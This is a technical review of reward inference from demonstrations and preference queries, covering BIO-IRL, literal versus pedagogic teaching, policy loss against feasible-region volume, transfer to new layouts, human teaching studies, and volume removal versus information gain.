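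### Demonstrations chosen to teach

The feasible region can also overstate the uncertainty, because it does not reflect why the learner saw these demonstrations and not others. Suppose a teacher shows only the bottom-row trajectory. If grey were three times as bad as white, a good teacher would have started from the top right, where one demonstration gives all the information about the reward that the policy can provide. The choice of the bottom row is therefore evidence that grey is less than three times as bad as white.

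Brown and Niekum's Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL) uses this kind of evidence. For each candidate reward R, it computes the optimal policy and uses SCOT to find the demonstrations that a good teacher of R would give. It keeps as many of these as the learner actually saw and scores both sets with the angle-based measure of informativeness. The absolute difference between the scores is the information gap. The likelihood of the demonstrations D is

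P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ·gap(D, R)) × ∏ P(a | s, R),

where the product is the softmax likelihood and λ reflects how confident the learner is that the teacher chose well. With λ = 0, this is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

For the bottom-row trajectory, the information gap is 0.065 if the weights are (−1, −3). If they are (−1, −2), the bottom row is one of two equally good first choices for SCOT, and the gap is zero if SCOT picks it. In that case, the information term favours (−1, −2) by a factor of 1.9 when λ = 10 and about 680 when λ = 100. The feasible region includes both weight vectors and doesn't distinguish between them.

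Brown and Niekum illustrate BIO-IRL with a row of orange, white and black states and a single demonstration. Several policies are consistent with the demonstration, and ordinary Bayesian IRL gives the same likelihood to every reward that leads to one of them. BIO-IRL gives higher probability to rewards under which orange and black are equally good and both better than white. If black were the best colour, a good teacher would have started at the left end and walked all the way to the right.

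They also tested BIO-IRL on a simulated task of putting a ball into one of four bins at the corners of a table, represented as a 6 × 6 grid. The features indicated whether the ball was on the table or in a particular bin. For each of 50 random rewards, SCOT provided demonstrations one at a time. BIO-IRL, with λ = 100, learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. This test was close to a best case for BIO-IRL, because SCOT provided the demonstrations and BIO-IRL assumes that the teacher behaves like SCOT.

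If the demonstrator isn't trying to teach, the same reasoning misleads the learner. Someone with true weights of (−1, −3) might happen to start in the bottom row, and a learner with λ = 100 would then treat those weights as 680 times less likely than (−1, −2). Cakmak and Lopes found that people often don't choose the best demonstrations even when they are trying to teach.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare the two ways a robot can misjudge whether a human is teaching. A literal human simply does the task, while a pedagogic human tries to teach. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the human is pedagogic. They prove that a pedagogic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so switching to a pedagogic robot can't help,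 and if the human starts teaching a literal robot, that can't make the result worse. The proof assumes that each robot responds optimally to the human it expects, and BIO-IRL's penalty only approximates that response.

The feasible region also helps explain the asymmetry. If an error-free demonstrator is teaching and the learner ignores this, the region is larger than necessary but still contains the true weights. A learner that wrongly assumes teaching may almost rule out the true weights.

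Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people, who crossed grids where each of three tile colours was either safe or cost two points. Some were told that another person would learn from their demonstrations. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal humans than the literal robot did with pedagogic ones. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

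Part of the reason may be that people differ. The pedagogic model better described only 70% of those who were asked to teach. In simulations, this much variation lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. People must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too. A model that predicted people's actions better did not help the robot infer the reward more accurately.

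## Does a smaller region lead to better behaviour?

A learner usually infers a reward in order to act on it, and many different weights lead to the same actions. Brown and Niekum therefore judge teaching by its policy loss,

w*·(μ_π* − μ_π̂),

where w* holds the true weights and the two vectors are the expected feature counts of the teacher's policy π* and of the learner's policy π̂, which is optimal for the learned weights. Shrinking the feasible region reduces this loss only if it removes weights that lead to different behaviour.

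In the six-cell grid with true weights (−1, −3), the behavioural equivalence class fills 0.060 of the disc. A teacher who aims for a volume below 0.05 will never finish, although one demonstration from the top right is enough to teach the policy. A teacher who aims for 0.13 can stop after the bottom-row trajectory, which leaves 0.125. But for 52% of the weights in that region, an agent starting from the top right cuts through the grey cell, for a loss of 0.415. A threshold of 0.1 would work here, but the teacher needs the volume of the equivalence class to know that, and a teacher who can compute that volume can check the constraints directly.

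Volume also ignores how serious a mistake is. If grey were 300 times as bad as white, the bottom-row trajectory would be the same and would still leave 0.125 of the disc, but cutting through the grey cell would lose 267.7 instead of 0.415. (Much of that difference comes from using bigger numbers. With both weight vectors scaled to length 1, the losses are 0.89 and 0.13.)

### On the edge of the equivalence class

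Brown and Niekum's Proposition 1 is not quite right that any weights in the equivalence class give zero policy loss, provided that the reward isn't the same in every state. The weights (0, −1) satisfy both of the grid's constraints, w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0, and they give grey and white cells different rewards. But the reward for white cells is 0, so an agent in the top right gets a return of 0 whether it goes home or wanders over white cells forever. Under the true weights, wandering forever has a return of −10, a loss of 5.90.

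Brown and Niekum assume that a policy chooses at random among equally good actions. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. An agent with weights (0, −1) that breaks ties this way eventually gets home, but its expected return from the top right is −8.78 under the true weights, a loss of 4.68.

Ties like this one are the reason Brown and colleagues use strict inequalities in their alignment test.

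The claim holds inside the region, away from its edges. Every constraint with a nonzero normal is strict there, so any action the teacher rejected is either worse under the learned weights or has the same expected feature counts as the teacher's choice. In the second case, it gives the same expected return under any reward weights. If ties have flattened the region, the same argument works inside the flat region, because actions tied throughout it are also tied under the true weights.

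A point drawn uniformly from the region has zero probability of landing on an edge. Optimisation methods are riskier because linear programs often return corners, and a method that penalises nonzero weights might well choose (0, −1). Points near the edge can also cause trouble. With weights (−0.001, −1), going home is strictly better than wandering, but only by 0.006, so a planner that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best could still wander. Requiring every constraint to hold by a margin, as Komanduru and Honorio do, makes such results less likely.

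### Moving to another layout

Even in the interior, zero loss is guaranteed only in the environment that produced the constraints. In the layout where the detour has two more white cells, it is worthwhile only if grey is more than 3.786 times as bad as white. An agent with the true weights therefore cuts through the grey cell. But 69% of the full policy's wedge lies above that ratio, and an agent with any of those weights takes the detour, for a loss of 0.707, even though the same weights cause no loss in the original grid.

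A teacher could prevent this in the original grid by comparing the path through grey with bumping into a wall first, which limits grey to at most 3.195 times as bad as white. However, Larian and colleagues prove that in one environment some ambiguity remains even after all possible feedback.

Their theorem concerns two environments with the same features and true weights. Suppose two trajectories in the second environment have a difference in feature counts that is not a weighted sum of such differences in the first. Then some wrong weights fit all feedback from the first environment but contradict feedback from the second.

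The proof constructs such weights by taking the new difference and subtracting its projection onto the space spanned by the first environment's differences. The remainder, u, is perpendicular to all those differences, so replacing w* with w* + εu changes no comparison in the first environment. At least one comparison in the second environment depends on ε, and a large enough ε with the right sign reverses it.

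For example, the original grid has no red cells, so u can point along the red axis. If the true weights for white, grey and red are (−1, −3, −3), a learner might give red a weight of +1 and still behave perfectly in that grid. If the grey cell is then painted red, an agent starting from the top right will step onto it and stay there by repeatedly moving into the wall. No amount of feedback in the original grid could have prevented the resulting loss of 23.9.

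The theorem doesn't by itself imply a loss in the second environment, because the two trajectories that the wrong weights misrank may be ones the agent would never choose.

Larian and colleagues' two small grids, whose regions are nested, seem to illustrate the milder problem of different thresholds, because one layout with both colours is normally enough to span two features. Teaching in the grid with the smaller region gives a reward that works in both grids. Teaching only in the grid with the larger region can leave weights that fail in the other grid.

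To find out how common such differences are, they sampled 200 layouts of two rows and three columns, with 40 layouts for each number of grey cells from one to five. They placed the terminal cell at random and drew the region left by all optimal demonstrations in each layout. Some regions were thin wedges, while others, typically in layouts with more grey cells, were much larger. The regions clearly vary in size, but they are shown only as pictures, without the volumes needed to tell by how much.

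More grey cells can leave a larger region. For example, if the terminal cell is white and the other five are grey, the agent never has to choose between colours. When going home is optimal, every constraint reduces to w1 ≤ 0.1·w0, which leaves half the disc. This constrains the weights only loosely, but it is enough for the learner to act well in that layout.

Larian and colleagues also measured policy loss in ten grid worlds that the teacher had not used. When their HSCOT algorithm chose the feedback, the average loss was zero for every kind of feedback. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to substantially higher losses.

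In the lava worlds, random emergency stops led to lower losses than random comparisons, although stops had left the larger region at every budget in the small white-and-grey grid. This is probably because stops tended to come just before the robot entered lava, which has by far the largest weight, −8, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava. Larian and colleagues didn't report volumes for the lava worlds, so stops may have left the smaller region there.

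### What people learn from small regions

An algorithm can apply every constraint that a demonstration implies, but a person watching the same demonstration may notice only some of them. A set of demonstrations that leaves a small region when every constraint is applied may therefore not teach a person more than one that leaves a larger region.

Lee and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 54 participants, who watched demonstrations in three simple grid games. Each person saw two or three demonstrations per game, which carried low, medium or the maximum possible information, with a smaller remaining region counting as more information. Participants then had to find the best path in six new layouts of each game. They succeeded 61% of the time after the most informative demonstrations, 65% after medium-information ones and 67% after low-information ones. The differences were not statistically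 significant (p = 0.30), but their order is the opposite of what we would expect if smaller regions led to better behaviour. Participants also tended to rate the demonstrations that were most informative by this measure as the least informative.

The area was much better at predicting which test questions would be hard. Across this study and a second one, with 162 participants in total, people answered 89% of the easy questions correctly, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

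In the second study, everyone saw five demonstrations per game, always including the most informative set. On hard tests, people who saw only highly informative demonstrations found 46% of the best paths, while those who started with easier examples found 34%. The two groups had similar overall scores. Lee and colleagues suggest that some participants were copying what they had seen, which would help most when the demonstrations resembled the tests.

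*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to isolating the effect of how demonstrations are chosen, because all four groups ended with the same region area in each game. For half of the 216 participants, the teacher chose demonstrations to contradict what the person probably expected. For example, someone who has seen a robot take two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud might expect it to take four extra steps to avoid two patches. If it walks straight through, the person learns that mud isn't as bad as they thought. For the other half, the teacher considered only single departures from the robot's path, as in the standard constraints.

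The surprising demonstrations raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83%. Overall performance did not differ significantly. People therefore learned different things even though the areas were equal.

Another problem is that the region is computed as if people absorb everything they are shown. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) instead model a person's beliefs as a set of possible weight vectors. Each demonstration reduces the importance of vectors that conflict with it, without excluding them. When a person gives a wrong answer, the model shifts towards weights that would explain the mistake.

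One study compared three groups of 68 people. One group saw a fixed series of demonstrations, another also took tests and received corrections, and the third received extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes. The average loss in the final test was 0.42, 0.29 and 0.24, respectively. Only the 43% reduction from the first group to the third was statistically significant, and most of it came from the harder of the two games, where the loss fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in each group, so the improvement probably didn't come from more teaching. The groups' ratings of their own understanding didn't differ significantly.

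Narayan (2025) tried showing people mistakes as well in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*. All 39 participants saw the same correct demonstrations. During practice tests, one group only predicted the robot's path, another also explained its reasoning, and a third explained and corrected a wrong path based on common errors from earlier research. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct answers or in the loss, either immediately or when 30 participants returned about a day later.

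The thesis nevertheless concludes that explanations and erroneous examples improve retention, because the groups given them gave more correct answers on the second test while the control group gave fewer. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for loss). Narayan also found that people who reasoned about rewards and trade-offs generally did best. This evidence is weak too, because 15 people reasoned this way and no other reasoning style had more than four.

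Only the first 2021 study deliberately varied the size of the final region, and it used two or three demonstrations per game. A smaller region might still help people who have more time to work out what the demonstrations imply.

### Questions that remove volume but teach nothing

Volume can also mislead a robot that chooses its own questions. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that asks a person which of two trajectories is better, designing each pair to remove as much volume as possible from the space of weights. In a simulated driving task, it learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively.

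Removing as much volume as possible is a sensible goal if people never make mistakes. Suppose a share p of the remaining weights favours the first trajectory. The expected share of the volume removed is then 2p(1 − p), which is highest when the question splits the region in half.

With noisy answers, no weight vector is ruled out completely. Instead, the robot multiplies the probability of each vector by the chance that a person with those weights would have given the observed answer. The "volume removed" is the total probability lost before the robot rescales the remainder to add up to 1. If P(q) is the overall probability of answer q, the expected loss is

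1 − Σ P(q)².

The volume a question removes is highest when all answers are equally likely. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) proves that a question with identical options achieves this maximum. If the two trajectories are the same, a person picks each with probability one half, whatever their weights are. Either answer halves the probability of every weight vector, which counts as removing half the volume. After rescaling, every vector has the same probability as before, so the robot has learned nothing.

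They propose choosing questions by information gain instead, which is

H(q) − E[H(q | w)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the robot is about the answer, and the second is how uncertain the person would be when giving it. Identical options make both terms equal, so the gain is zero.

Suppose a robot in the six-cell grid assigns equal probability to the true weights being (−1, −2) and (−1, −3), and people choose between routes from the top right according to a softmax model with α = 10.

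| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same route twice | 0.50000 | 0 bits |
| Through grey or the way round | 0.49997 | 0.91 bits |
| The way round, with or without bumping into a wall first | 0.005 | 0 bits |

Volume removal narrowly prefers the useless question, although the choice between grey and the way round would almost settle the matter.

The printed proof mistakenly squares the probability of each answer for a given weight vector before averaging over the vectors, whereas Bıyık and colleagues' formula for sampled weights averages first. A question with identical options gets the top score either way. However, the useful question in the table would score only 0.02 with the proof's order, which contradicts their own example, where an easy, informative question ties with an uninformative one.

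In practice, volume removal often works because the optimiser gets stuck at a question that doesn't maximise its objective. Even then, the options may be too similar for people to compare. In one of Bıyık and colleagues' examples, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) likewise concludes that volume removal isn't the right objective.

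*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares the two methods in four simulated environments and in studies with real users, who answered 15 questions chosen by each method. Information gain led to faster learning in every case and to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as for the time it takes to answer, and stop when no question's information is worth more than its penalty. Someone still has to decide how much a bit is worth, but the robot can't keep asking questions forever to reach a volume that is unreachable.

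### Information about weights, or about what to do

Information gain still measures knowledge of the weights, not how well the learner will behave. Suppose a learner already knows the full policy in the six-cell grid and can ask whether cutting through grey is better than bumping into a wall and then going round. If all directions in the wedge are equally likely and the answer is always correct, the question provides 0.70 bits. But it can't reduce the policy loss in this grid, which is already zero.

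The same question is useful if the agent will work in the layout with the longer detour. With weights of length 1, its best route from the top right before asking is the detour, which has an expected loss of 0.064. Choosing the route after hearing the answer lowers the expected loss to 0.010.

A program can estimate this benefit from a sample of weight vectors. For each vector wᵢ, it finds the optimal policy and stores its expected feature counts μᵢ. If the learner acts on wᵢ when wⱼ is true, its loss is wⱼ·(μⱼ − μᵢ). Averaging over j gives the expected loss of each policy, and the program can pick the policy with the lowest. To evaluate a question, it groups the vectors by the answer each one implies and repeats the calculation for each group. This is slower than counting how many points a constraint removes, because it requires solving a planning problem for every sampled vector.

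Brown and Niekum compared active learning methods that included both approaches. One method chose queries by the risk of a large policy loss, measured by the 95th percentile, and another chose the query with the largest expected change in the learner's beliefs. Both ended up ahead of asking about the state with the most uncertain action.

Action uncertainty has a weakness similar to that of volume removal. Uncertainty can be highest where two actions are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one the agent takes. Policy loss avoids this problem, but the learner has to know which environments it will act in, or at least have a reasonable sample of them.
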